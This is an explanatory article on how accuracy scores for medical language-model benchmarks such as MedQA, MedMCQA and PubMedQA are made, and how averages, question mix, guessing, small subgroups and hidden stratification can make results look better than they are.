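# What a single accuracy score hides in medical AI, and why benchmark results can be too optimistic

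## What medical AI benchmarks measure and what their scores are taken to show

A medical AI benchmark is a fixed set of medical tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems with one another and, more loosely, with people. Most of these systems are now large language models (LLMs, or "models" for short), which learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions and write in ordinary language. A typical benchmark for them is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and the result is usually a single number, accuracy, which is the share of questions the model answered correctly. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the 100 most cited papers on medical LLMs from the preceding five years and found that 60% relied on public benchmarks made from medical exams, while the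 other 40% used hospital data.

### How an accuracy score is made

The benchmark that appears most often in those papers is MedQA. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020), which introduced MedQA, gives this example. A 27-year-old man has had pain on urinating for three days. He uses condoms with his girlfriend but had unprotected sex once on a recent trip to Cancun. He has type 1 diabetes, and his mother has rheumatoid arthritis. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture is negative. The model has to pick the most likely cause from four options: *Chlamydia trachomatis*, systemic lupus erythematosus, *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* or *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium that causes syphilis. The answer key supplied with the questions lists chlamydia as correct.

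A program compares the model's answer to each question with the answer key and gives one point for a match. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, so a model that gets 1,205 of 1,273 questions right has an accuracy of 94.7%. Every question counts equally, and a lucky guess counts as much as a reasoned answer. With four options per question, random guessing gives an accuracy of about 25%.

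Even simple grading can mark correct answers wrong because of their format. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks for *Medmarks*. In early trials, their grading program rejected correct answers that the models had phrased in an unexpected form, so they had to write a more tolerant one. Vals AI's public leaderboard *MedQA* (2026) lists the model Command R+ at 2.65%, far below what random guessing would produce. Vals AI notes that this model struggled to give its answers in the required pattern, so the score probably reflects formatting much more than medical ignorance.

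### The three main exam sets

The English part of MedQA has 12,723 questions collected from real and mock versions of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Most published scores refer to the 1,273 questions set aside for testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (2024) describes the exam's three steps. Students usually take Step 1 after their second year of medical school, and it covers basic science as applied to clinical situations. Step 2 covers the clinical knowledge a doctor needs to treat patients under supervision, and Step 3 covers the knowledge needed to practise alone, mostly with outpatients. MedQA combines questions from all three steps. Jin and colleagues examined 100 of the English questions and found that 98 described a patient and two asked for a single piece of knowledge.

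MedMCQA (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) contains 193,155 questions from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from practice tests for those exams. The questions average about 13 words, against roughly 117 in MedQA. Descriptions of what they test differ. Pal and colleagues describe most of them as open-ended and count more than ten types of reasoning. *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2022) describes them as more knowledge-centred than the American questions in MedQA, and *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) describes the typical item as a request for a single fact. Their short length supports the two later descriptions, since 13 words leave little room for a patient with findings to weigh.

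*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) uses research abstracts rather than patient cases. It takes papers whose titles are questions, removes the conclusion from each abstract, and requires an answer of yes, no or maybe. One example is whether statins before coronary bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, afterwards. The abstract reports atrial fibrillation in 16% of patients who took statins and 33% of those who did not, and the correct answer is "yes". Because the abstract contains the evidence, the task is largely reading comprehension. "Yes" is the correct answer to 55% of the expert-labelled questions, so a program that always answered "yes" would score 55%.

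### Where scores stand in late 2026

In 2020, the best method MedQA's creators found scored 36.7% on the English questions. Google's Med-PaLM later reached 67.2%, above the exam's pass mark of roughly 60%. Its successor, Med-PaLM 2, scored 86.5%, according to *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023). Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fourteen models in September 2026. The table shows their best result on each set, with its 95% confidence interval, beside the human score that researchers usually quote.

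| Benchmark | Questions used | Best model | Human figure | Whose score the human figure is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 94.7% (93.3–95.8) | 87% | A 95th-percentile candidate in the real US exam |
| MedMCQA | 1,000 | 83.8% (81.4–86.0) | 90% | Top candidates in the Indian exams |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 81.6% (78.0–84.8) | 78% | A single human; the annotators were medical degree candidates |

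Papers often label the figures in the last column "expert". The 87% appears to come from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which used the score of a 95th-percentile USMLE candidate as the human reference for a different benchmark. No panel of doctors took MedQA to produce it. The paper that introduced MedQA gives no human figure, on the grounds that the best students earn almost full marks while the weakest fail. A model "above expert level" on MedQA therefore gets a larger share of questions right than a very good candidate gets on a closely related exam. On PubMedQA the lead over the human figure is marginal, and on MedMCQA the best model is still behind.

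In April 2026, Vals AI ranked OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, first on MedQA with 96.5%. This is slightly higher than the score in the table, but the two are not strictly comparable because Vals AI used 2,000 questions drawn at random from MedQA. By then, thirteen models had scored above 95%. Vals AI declared the benchmark saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the ceiling to separate good models, and stopped running it on new releases. Nananukul and Kejriwal draw a similar conclusion from their own results. The confidence intervals of their four leading models overlap on every benchmark, so the ranking separates tiers of models but does not settle the order within the top tier.

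Scores on PubMedQA have barely changed. Liévin and colleagues already listed one above 81% in 2023. A newer set, MedBullets, consists of exam-preparation cases posted since April 2022. Every model in the 2026 test scored lower on MedBullets than on MedQA, by 5.5 to 16.2 percentage points, and the best reached 89.1%.

Harder exam sets may only postpone saturation. *MedXpertQA* (2025) reports that senior medical students and trainees answer between 42% and 46% of its questions correctly. In May 2026 Warner and colleagues called the benchmark largely unsolved, with an average of about 24% across the models they ran. But LLM Stats' page of reported *MedXpertQA* scores lists Meta's Muse Spark at 78.4%.

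### Cognitive demand and difficulty

Two questions can count equally towards a score but require quite different thinking. Educators usually describe these differences using Bloom's taxonomy, which dates from 1956. The 2001 revision has six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create.

The man with painful urination illustrates all of these levels. Recalling which bacterium causes chlamydia is remembering. Explaining why an ordinary urine culture misses that bacterium is understanding, and choosing the standard antibiotic for a confirmed infection is applying. The exam question itself is at about the level of analysis, because the reader has to pick out the trip and the negative culture and set aside the diabetes and the mother's arthritis. Deciding whether to treat at once or wait for a further test is evaluating, and drawing up a plan that covers the patient, his girlfriend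 and the follow-up is creating. An item's cognitive demand is the kind of thinking it requires.

Researchers have placed the same benchmark at different points on this scale. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels*, built a three-level medical test based on Bloom's scheme. They put both MedQA and MedMCQA on the lowest level, as checks of basic knowledge in which the model has to recognise the right option. MedQA's developers had classed nearly all its English questions as problems that need several steps of reasoning. Both descriptions can be right, because a student has to work the answer out, while a model that was trained on text containing the same case may simply retrieve it.

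An error rate on its own is a poor guide to the kind of thinking a test demands, because difficulty is a separate property. Test designers define difficulty by results. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), for instance, sets the ends of its scale at the questions with the highest and lowest shares of correct answers from examinees. An obscure enzyme deficiency can make a pure recall question very hard, and a textbook heart attack can make a reasoning question easy. The 2026 scores are consistent with this, as the best models miss about 16% of MedMCQA's short questions and only 5% of MedQA's long cases, although garbled wording and doubtful answer keys account for some of the MedMCQA errors.

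### Construct validity

Psychologists use the word construct for a trait or ability that no instrument can measure directly, such as intelligence or depression. Construct validity, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955, is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is supposed to measure. Alaa and colleagues apply this idea to AI. The model takes the place of the person tested, an ability such as diagnostic reasoning is the construct, the benchmark is the test, and accuracy is the score. A claim about the model's abilities is an inference from the score, and it needs evidence beyond the score.

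The Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire from the 1960s, illustrates two kinds of validity. Criterion validity is agreement with an outside outcome, here a psychiatrist's diagnosis. Content validity is how well a test covers its subject. A 1982 review found that the inventory properly captured six of the nine official criteria for depression, covered two in part and left out agitation. For MedQA, criterion validity depends on whether models with higher scores also diagnose real patients more accurately, and content validity depends on whether the benchmark covers the conditions that a given hospital treats. Hospital records could in principle answer both questions.

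Licensing exams for humans have some evidence of this sort behind them, such as studies comparing doctors' USMLE scores with their later professional success. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the same exams work the same way for LLMs. Their doubt seems fair, because a student who passes has also spent years on wards. The exam can indicate skills it doesn't test because people tend to develop them alongside the skills it does test. Researchers would need to show that this connection also holds for a model.

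### From a score to a benefit for patients

Researchers and companies sometimes make claims about models without such a demonstration. Singhal and colleagues presented their results as "rapid progress towards physician-level performance in medical question answering". They also had doctors compare the model's written answers with those of physicians, and they called for further study in real settings. Companies can be less careful. For example, *System Health Leads the Industry in Accuracy on MedQA* (Kang and Dulout, 2026) promotes a commercial tool based on its results on 500 MedQA questions.

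To get from "scores 95%" to "helps patients", a reader has to accept four further claims. One is that the items resemble the cases met in practice. The man in the example has one illness, a tidy history and a single correct answer, while many real patients have several illnesses or none that anyone can name, and much clinical work is not diagnosis in the first place. Another is that the format resembles the task. Nobody hands a doctor four options, and the patient may not mention Cancun unless someone asks. (When researchers withhold the options, the same models score far lower.)

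The third claim is that the metric reflects what clinicians value. A model that scores 94.7% on MedQA gets 68 questions wrong, and each error counts the same, whether the model confused two vitamins or would have sent home a patient who needed emergency care. A clear explanation or an admission of doubt adds nothing to the score. The last claim is that users act well on the output. A correct suggestion doesn't help if the doctor ignores it, or if a patient has described the symptoms so badly that it addresses the wrong problem.

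Each of these links can fail while the others hold. A benchmark built from real hospital records can still give the model every finding at the start, and a model that makes excellent diagnoses can still leave a busy clinic's decisions unchanged. A low exam score can also mislead, because a model that recalls rare syndromes poorly might still summarise letters well. A randomised trial that measures patients' health tests the whole chain at once, but trials take too much time and money to run for every new model.

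### What benchmarks do well

Benchmarks cost little to run. Nananukul and Kejriwal paid $60.60 to put 3,076 questions to twelve models, about a sixth of a cent per answer. Anyone with the questions and the answer key can repeat the run. Tests that depend on confidential patient records are harder to repeat, so Warner and colleagues built their suite entirely from open datasets. Fixed questions also let researchers compare models over time. Scores on MedQA rose from 36.7% to 94.7%, which is a real change on the same test, even if later models may have seen some of the questions in training. Despite their criticism, Alaa and colleagues do not dispute that benchmarks have driven progress in machine learning.

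Benchmark scores are most dependable for ruling models out. A model that cannot pick chlamydia from four options is unlikely to identify it without them, provided that the grading program read its answers correctly. This matters most for hospitals that must keep patient data on their own machines and therefore have to choose among small models, which vary widely in quality. Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B are nearly the same size, yet in the 2026 test they scored 91.9% and 67.5% on MedQA. A hospital could reasonably rule out Llama 3.1 8B on that evidence, but it would not have similar grounds for preferring the model that scored 94.7% to the one that scored 94.4%.

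## How an average score hides uneven performance

A model's accuracy on a benchmark is an average, so models with very different strengths and weaknesses can get the same score. This is easiest to see if we split the questions into types and write the score as a sum over those types.

### Accuracy as a weighted mean

Let wₖ be the share of questions that belong to type k, and let aₖ be the model's accuracy on that type. Then

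overall accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … = Σ wₖaₖ

where the shares add up to 1. The people who assemble the benchmark fix the shares. The model's abilities affect only the accuracies.

Suppose a test consists of recall questions, which need one fact, and reasoning questions, which need several findings or steps. The table shows the scores of two invented models on two versions of the test.

| | Accuracy on recall | Accuracy on reasoning | Score if two thirds are recall | Score if two thirds are reasoning |
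|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 76.7% | 63.3% |
| Model B | 78% | 70% | 75.3% | 72.7% |

Model A scores about one point higher than Model B on the first version and about nine points lower on the second, although neither model has changed. Model A is 12 points ahead on recall and 20 points behind on reasoning, so the two tie when 12w = 20(1 − w), where w is the share of recall questions. This gives w = 62.5%, and Model A ranks first only when the share is higher.

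The ranking can reverse like this only if each model is better at one type of question. If Model A were ahead on both types, it would stay ahead on any mix, provided that both models took the same test. When models take different tests, a model that is worse on both types can still score higher. A third model with 88% on recall and 48% on reasoning is worse than Model A on both, but it would get 74.7% on the recall-heavy version, well above Model A's 63.3% on the other version. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It is a good reason not to compare one model's MedQA score with another model's MedMCQA score.

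The formula also shows that the same overall score can come from very different accuracies on each part. If we know only that a model scored 76.7% on the recall-heavy version, its accuracy on reasoning could be anything from 30% to 100%. A very high score narrows the range. At 94.7%, a model must get at least 84% of the reasoning questions right if they make up a third of the test. But a model with a very high score can still fail a small group of questions entirely. The best model on MedQA in September 2026 missed 68 questions, so it could in principle have failed every question on a condition that appears 60 times.

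### Who chooses the mix

On the US medical licensing exam (USMLE), 60–70% of Step 1 questions test the application of basic science and 20–25% test diagnosis, according to USMLE's *Step 1 Exam Content*. USMLE's *Step 2 CK Exam Content* lists no separate share for basic science, although questions on patient care may still draw on it. It lists 16–20% for diagnosis, 13–17% for laboratory and other diagnostic studies, and 8–12% for drug treatment. USMLE says on both pages that the percentages can change at any time.

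Researchers have had to measure recall and reasoning separately, because these categories don't correspond to them. The categories do show that exam writers choose the mix of question types, and their choice is sensible for students at a given stage of training. MedQA combines all three steps, so its mix doesn't match the plan for any one of them, and there is no reason to expect it to match the work of a particular clinic. If a benchmark publishes accuracy by question type, a hospital can put its own shares into the formula and get a score that better fits its work.

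Outside medicine, researchers have measured how the mix of questions affects models' scores and rankings. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes a collection of 54 benchmarks with a subject and skill label on each question. Among 15 open-weight models, 29.5% of pairs ranked in opposite order on science questions and on questions about art and sports. Pairs with similar overall scores typically differed by 1.2 points overall but by 4.7 points within individual subjects. When researchers drew test sets of 1,000 questions to match four different mixes, a model's score shifted by 3.4 points on average. A shift of that size could easily reorder closely matched models, such as the top two on MedQA, which are 0.3 points apart.

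### Errors that count the same

Even with the right mix of questions, accuracy doesn't measure how much harm errors do. A score can include harm by giving each question type a weight hₖ for the damage a typical error causes, then adding up wₖ(1 − aₖ)hₖ across types. Suppose two models each miss 50 of 1,000 questions, so both score 95%. One makes 50 minor errors, while the other makes 45 minor errors and five dangerous ones. If a minor error counts as 1 and a dangerous error as 20, their harm totals are 50 and 145.

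Agreeing on how to weight errors is difficult. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had doctors set the weights, using 100 cases based on doctors' written questions to specialists. Three physicians rated each plausible action in a case from 1 to 9. A 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could. Ratings closer to the middle indicate milder harm, and severe errors count most in the final score. Wu and colleagues found that omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. A multiple-choice exam can hardly detect omissions, because the model only has to choose from actions already listed.

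### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

Medical imaging researchers described the same problem before language models became the main subject of medical benchmarks. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) used the term hidden stratification for data containing unrecognised groups of cases on which a model may perform very differently.

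Their main example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the space around it. They examined a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and measured its area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model's overall AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, in line with published results.

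A radiologist then reviewed the model's mistakes and found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out. The AUC was 0.94 on images with a drain but only 0.77 on images without one. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and treated, while untreated cases can be fatal. Because 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected how well the model performed on the patients who needed it least.

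The paper's other examples are less alarming. A model for hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of subtle ones. There were only 38 subtle fractures, so the lower figure reflects about four misses. On X-rays of the upper limb, the AUC was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this gap was unlikely to matter in practice because the finding is rarely urgent.

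They tried three ways to find such groups. An expert can label groups in advance, but only the ones they think of. An expert can also look for patterns in the errors, as the radiologist did with the drains. The third way is for a program to sort the images into clusters and compare their error rates. The clustering separated images with and without drains fairly well but did not find the groups in the upper-limb X-rays.

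The problem persists in newer models. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that many methods for improving a model's performance on its weakest group assume that developers know which group each case belongs to, but the records needed to determine this are often incomplete. Groups also overlap, which makes it harder to tell which characteristic explains the errors. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined models that classify regions of mammograms. Distorted breast tissue raised the risk of a missed abnormality even after the analysis accounted for breast density, race and age, while race and density had no significant link with missed abnormalities. Examining one characteristic at a time could have led researchers to attribute the missed abnormalities to the wrong one.

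Exam questions can also have hidden groups. If nobody has marked which questions need reasoning, a model's weakness on them is as hard to see as the weakness on cases without drains.

### Correcting for guessing

Once the questions have labels, directly comparing a model's accuracy on different types can mislead if the types have different numbers of answer options. A model that picks answers at random will get about half of true/false questions right, but only about a quarter of questions with four options.

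The usual correction assumes that a test-taker knows the answers to a share s of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. If c is the chance that a guess is right, then accuracy = s + (1 − s)c. Solving for s gives

s = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c)

For 75% on true/false questions, s is (0.75 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.5. For 62.5% on four-option questions, s is (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75, also 0.5. Both results are halfway between chance and a perfect score, so the 12.5-point gap between them comes entirely from the question format.

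*MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, uses this formula because its questions have different numbers of options. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts 1/(n − 1) for a wrong one, where n is the number of options. With n options, c is 1/n, and the average points per question equal s.

The correction for guessing matters when someone compares test formats or judges how good a score is in absolute terms. It cannot change a ranking on a test where every question has the same number of options, because it rescales all the scores in the same way. On PubMedQA, the best model scored 81.6%, and blind guessing among yes, no and maybe would get about 33%, so the corrected score is 72%. But always answering "yes" would get 55%, and with that as the baseline, the model's corrected score is 59% and the quoted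 human score of 78% becomes 51%.

The formula crudely assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses blindly, which leaves out someone who can rule out two of four options. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compared several scoring rules on 31 models and three general benchmarks. One rule, which applied the penalty for wrong answers and also let models decline to answer, ranked the models much as plain accuracy did. Rules that gave credit for eliminating wrong options, or for finding the right answer after a failed attempt, changed the ranking more. Guessing alone therefore seems to explain little of what plain accuracy misses.

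### Diagnosing skills from answers

A question can also belong to more than one type. Choosing a painkiller for someone with failing kidneys takes knowledge of both drugs and kidney disease, and a wrong answer doesn't show which was lacking. Cognitive diagnostic modelling, a method from educational testing, is designed to infer the missing skills from the whole pattern of answers. It starts with a table, called a Q-matrix, that lists the skills each question needs. It then uses the table to predict how someone with each possible combination of skills would answer.

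A test might have one question on kidney disease, one on drugs and two that require knowledge of both. In the simplest version of the method, a person can answer a question only if they have every skill it requires.

| Skills mastered | Kidney question | Drug question | Combined question 1 | Combined question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Kidney disease only | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
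| Drugs only | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| Both | right | right | right | right |

A student who gets only the kidney question right and a student who gets only the drug question right both score 25%, but they match different rows. Real answers rarely match a row exactly, so the method picks the row with the fewest mismatches. A student who misses only the drug question differs from the last row in one place and from every other row in at least two. The method therefore classifies this student as having mastered both skills and treats the wrong answer as a slip.

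Four questions are not always enough to tell which skills a student has. If a student gets both single-skill questions right and both combined questions wrong, the results differ by one answer from the "kidney disease only" row and by one answer from the "drugs only" row. A teacher might suspect that this student knows both subjects but can't combine them. The table has no row for that because it doesn't list combining knowledge as a skill.

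In *Fine-grained evaluation of large language models in medicine* (2026), Zheng, Liu and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this method to 41 models. They used 2,809 five-option questions from a Chinese test bank for medical students, covering 22 subject areas such as cardiology and dermatology. Experts had labelled each question with one to three areas. The 22 areas allow about 4.2 million combinations of mastered and unmastered areas, and the method assigns each model the combination that best fits its answers.

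Zheng and colleagues picked three models with nearly equal total scores to show what such totals hide. GLM-4.1v-9B-Thinking answered 1,914 questions correctly, GLM-4-Air 1,901 and MedGemma-27B 1,890. Of five areas where their results differed, GLM-4.1v-9B-Thinking had mastered two and the other models three each.

This example is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. No model mastered liver disorders or the area that combines ECG, hypertension and lipids, which leaves 20 areas. Only six models mastered fewer than 20, and GLM-4-Air and MedGemma-27B are not among them, so both must have mastered all 20, including the five in the example. Equal totals can go with different skills, as the two students show, but this example is weak evidence that they do so here.

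The labels are also coarse. By the paper's count, 35 of the 41 models have the same profile, with 20 areas mastered. They include OpenAI's o1, which got 2,548 questions right, and MedGemma-27B, which got over 600 fewer. For those models, the total number of correct answers is more informative than the profile.

Some areas have very few questions. Endocrinology has 454, but neuroscience and radiology have three each, and radiology is the area that separated the models most often. A model that gets 80% of radiology questions right would still miss at least one out of three about half the time. All 41 models failed on liver disorders, but that area has only 15 questions, and the fault could lie in the questions or the method. The models' plain accuracy on those 15 questions would be a useful check.

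The 22 areas are subjects, so a cardiology question counts as cardiology whether it requires recalling one fact or making a difficult judgement. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding skills such as history taking and clinical reasoning. The study is therefore better evidence on gaps between specialties than on a gap between recall and reasoning. Zheng and colleagues also note that their method does not account for how dangerous an error would be.

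Larger studies outside medicine suggest that the approach can work with enough data. *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) estimated 100 skills from the results of 3,811 models on 9,523 questions. Retraining the system from different starting points produced almost the same profiles. Three engineers checked a sample of the links between questions and skills, and 84% of those links were accepted by at least two of them.

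Skill-by-skill profiles may add little to a plain accuracy score. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.96 between models' estimated mastery and their plain accuracy. The profiles showed gaps between skills, but models that were good at one skill were mostly good at the others.

### The cost of splitting a score

Every split leaves fewer questions in each group. For n independent questions, the usual 95% confidence interval around an accuracy p is roughly

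p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 80% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is about 2 points either way for MedQA's 1,273 test questions and about 8 points either way for 100 questions. A comparison of two groups of questions is less certain still. If a model scores around 80% on 100 recall questions and on 100 reasoning questions, the interval for the difference is about 11 points either way. If the 1,273 questions were divided equally among 22 areas, each area would have about 58 questions and an interval of about 10 points either way.

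The true uncertainty can be larger. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a different calculation when questions come in related groups, such as several about the same text, because these are not independent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual intervals become unreliable below a few hundred questions. In the extreme case of a model that gets three out of three questions right, the usual formula gives 100% plus or minus zero. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, runs from 44% to 100%.

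Splitting the score by area also makes selective reporting easier. If a researcher tests a model in 22 areas and it has no real weakness in any of them, there is still a 68% chance that at least one will look significantly weak at the usual 5% level, assuming the tests are independent. A critic can publish only that result, and a company can do the same with an area where its product happened to do well. Researchers can address this by naming the areas before running the test, reporting all of them and adjusting for the number of comparisons.

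Specialists in exams for people have questioned whether most part scores are worth reporting. *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) describes a survey of 25 tests that compared how well a part score, such as the one for mathematics, and the total score estimated a person's true ability in that part. In 16 of the tests, no part score gave a better estimate than the total. A simulation suggested that, to be worth reporting, a part score needs about 20 questions and has to measure something clearly distinct from the other parts.

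Sinharay and colleagues also split a test for future teachers into short parallel forms, each with ten mathematics and ten science questions. On one form, 384 people did well in mathematics and badly in science. Only 68% of them scored higher in mathematics than in science on the next form. A teacher who relied on the first result would have sent many people to the wrong lessons. Sinharay and colleagues were also sceptical of cognitive diagnostic models, and wanted their users to show that the extra complexity improves on simpler scores.

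This is a serious objection to ranking models by part scores, and the correlation of 0.96 suggests that it applies to language models as well as to students. But it applies only to comparisons between test-takers. If every model scored exactly 20 points lower on reasoning than on recall, both scores would put the models in the same order, so the reasoning score would add nothing to the ranking. The low reasoning score would still matter a great deal to a hospital that wanted a model mainly for reasoning.

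Statistical methods can recover some of the lost precision. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) combines a model's measured accuracy on a topic with a prediction based on its results elsewhere, giving the prediction more weight when the topic has fewer questions. Across several benchmarks, including MedMCQA, this made the confidence intervals about 20% narrower on average. But it also pulls the estimate for a small topic towards what the other results suggest. If a model has a real weakness in a rare disease and the benchmark has ten questions about it, the method will tend to understate that weakness.

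## Exam questions sorted by recall and reasoning

Most exam benchmarks don't label questions by the kind of thinking they need, so several groups of researchers have added labels and recalculated models' accuracy for each type. In some studies doctors or educators assigned the labels, and in others a language model or a specially trained program did.

### Eleven benchmarks split in two

*Reasoning or Knowledge* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 12,609 questions from 11 benchmarks into a recall-heavy group and a reasoning-heavy group. One recall question is which test to run on corneal scrapings from a patient with suspected rabies. In one reasoning question, a mechanic becomes short of breath while repairing a tractor, and he is sweating and wheezing and has small pupils. The reader has to recognise pesticide poisoning before choosing a treatment.

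Thapa and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, instead of labelling all 12,609 questions by hand. They trained it on about 2,250 MedXpertQA questions that already had labels and tested it on 100 others, split evenly between recall and reasoning. The classifier matched the existing labels on 81% of the test questions, and medically trained annotators matched them on 79%. On 100 questions from the other benchmarks, the classifier agreed with medical experts 85% of the time.

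The classifier put 32.8% of all questions in the reasoning group. The table gives the share for each benchmark and the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini, the best general-purpose model tested. MMLU, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam are general tests, and the study used only their biomedical questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Share heavy on reasoning | o4-mini on recall | o4-mini on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
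| MedQA | 1,273 | 65.4% | 94.8% | 92.1% |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 8.5% | 81.0% | 77.9% |
| PubMedQA | 1,000 | 4.2% | 80.2% | 90.5% |
| MMLU | 1,535 | 11.7% | 83.4% | 87.2% |
| MedBullets, four options | 308 | 97.7% | 100.0% | 87.4% |
| MedBullets, five options | 308 | 97.7% | 85.7% | 85.4% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 68.3% | 41.7% | 45.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 147 | 21.8% | 15.8% | 0.0% |
| GPQA | 390 | 3.8% | 80.3% | 60.0% |
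| *The Lancet* | 412 | 31.8% | 81.1% | 80.2% |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) | 603 | 45.4% | 83.0% | 88.7% |
| All | 12,609 | 32.8% | 77.0% | 68.9% |

The model's overall accuracy was 74.4%, which is the weighted mean of the two figures in the last row:

0.672 × 77.0% + 0.328 × 68.9% = 74.3%

The remaining 0.1 points come from rounding. Two thirds of the questions test recall, so the overall score is much closer to the recall score. Every model in the study did worse on the reasoning questions. GPT-4o scored 73.0% on recall and 58.5% on reasoning, and HuatuoGPT-o1, a small model trained for medical reasoning, scored 56.9% and 44.8%.

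The 32.8% share of reasoning questions reflects the makeup of this collection more than medical exams in general. MedMCQA alone makes up a third of the questions and is almost entirely recall, while MedBullets appears twice. If every row counted equally, the share would be about 41%. The range across rows is more informative than the overall share. By this definition, a model's PubMedQA score is based on almost no reasoning questions, while its MedBullets score is based almost entirely on them.

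### Differences between benchmarks and within them

MedXpertQA supplies 40% of the reasoning questions in the study but only 9% of the recall questions, and it is much harder than most of the other benchmarks. *MedXpertQA* reports that its creators removed questions that AI models answered reliably and gave the remaining text questions ten options each. As a result, o4-mini correctly answers 41.7% of the recall questions in MedXpertQA, compared with 94.8% of those in MedQA. The average score on reasoning questions is low partly because so many of them come from a very hard test.

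Weighting the accuracies in the table by the numbers of questions gives each model's scores without MedXpertQA. o4-mini then gets about 81% of recall questions and 86% of reasoning questions right, whereas with MedXpertQA it scores eight points lower on reasoning than on recall. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 also score higher on reasoning without MedXpertQA, by three to five points. Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, still scores lower on reasoning, but the gap shrinks from 12 points to one. With MedXpertQA included, the same calculation reproduces the published totals to within a point, so rounding can't explain the reversal.

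Leaving out one benchmark is also an unfair test, because half of the remaining recall questions come from MedMCQA, which contains some faulty questions. A better test compares recall and reasoning questions within each benchmark, then averages the differences, giving more weight to benchmarks with many questions of both types. For o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, that average difference is less than one point.

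Within individual benchmarks, recall and reasoning scores do differ, but not always in the same direction. All five general-purpose models that Thapa and colleagues compared by benchmark scored 3 to 7 points lower on MedQA's reasoning questions than on its recall questions, but 5 to 10 points higher on NEJM's reasoning questions. They write that reasoning tends to lag behind recall on most tasks. For o4-mini, reasoning scores are lower on seven of the 11 tasks, but in four of those seven, whichever group of questions is smaller, recall or reasoning, has 32 questions or fewer.

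The study also included two sets of questions without answer options. HuatuoGPT-o1 scored 57.4% on the recall questions and 24.1% on the reasoning questions, a far larger gap than on the multiple-choice tests. But one set, BioASQ-QA, mainly tests facts, and the other, MedCaseReasoning, consists of diagnostic cases, so it is again hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the type of question and how much from the benchmark.

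### Exams from a single source

Studies of a single exam avoid this problem, and some of them find a gap. *MediQAl* (Bazoge, 2025) contains 32,603 questions that French medical students use to prepare for their national exams. GPT-4o labelled each one as testing understanding or reasoning. The multiple-choice test sets contain only questions that three small models all got wrong. On the test questions with a single correct answer, GPT-4o scored 65.0% on understanding and 54.6% on reasoning, and OpenAI's o3 scored 74.8% and 70.6%. With one exception, the larger models did worse on reasoning. This is better evidence for a gap than the pooled result from 11 benchmarks, because all the questions come from similar exams and went through the same filter.

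*Are AI tutors ready for the TCM classroom?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap in traditional Chinese medicine. It tested seven models on 7,903 questions from China's licensing exam for practitioners, sorted by the exam's own question formats: 5,239 test a single fact, 1,573 test whether the candidate can tell similar facts apart, 876 present a simple case and 215 a complex one. The best model, ByteDance's Doubao, scored 92.4% on single facts, 80.5% on simple cases and 77.9% on complex cases. Its overall accuracy of 91.2% hides the lower scores on cases because they make up only 14% of the questions.

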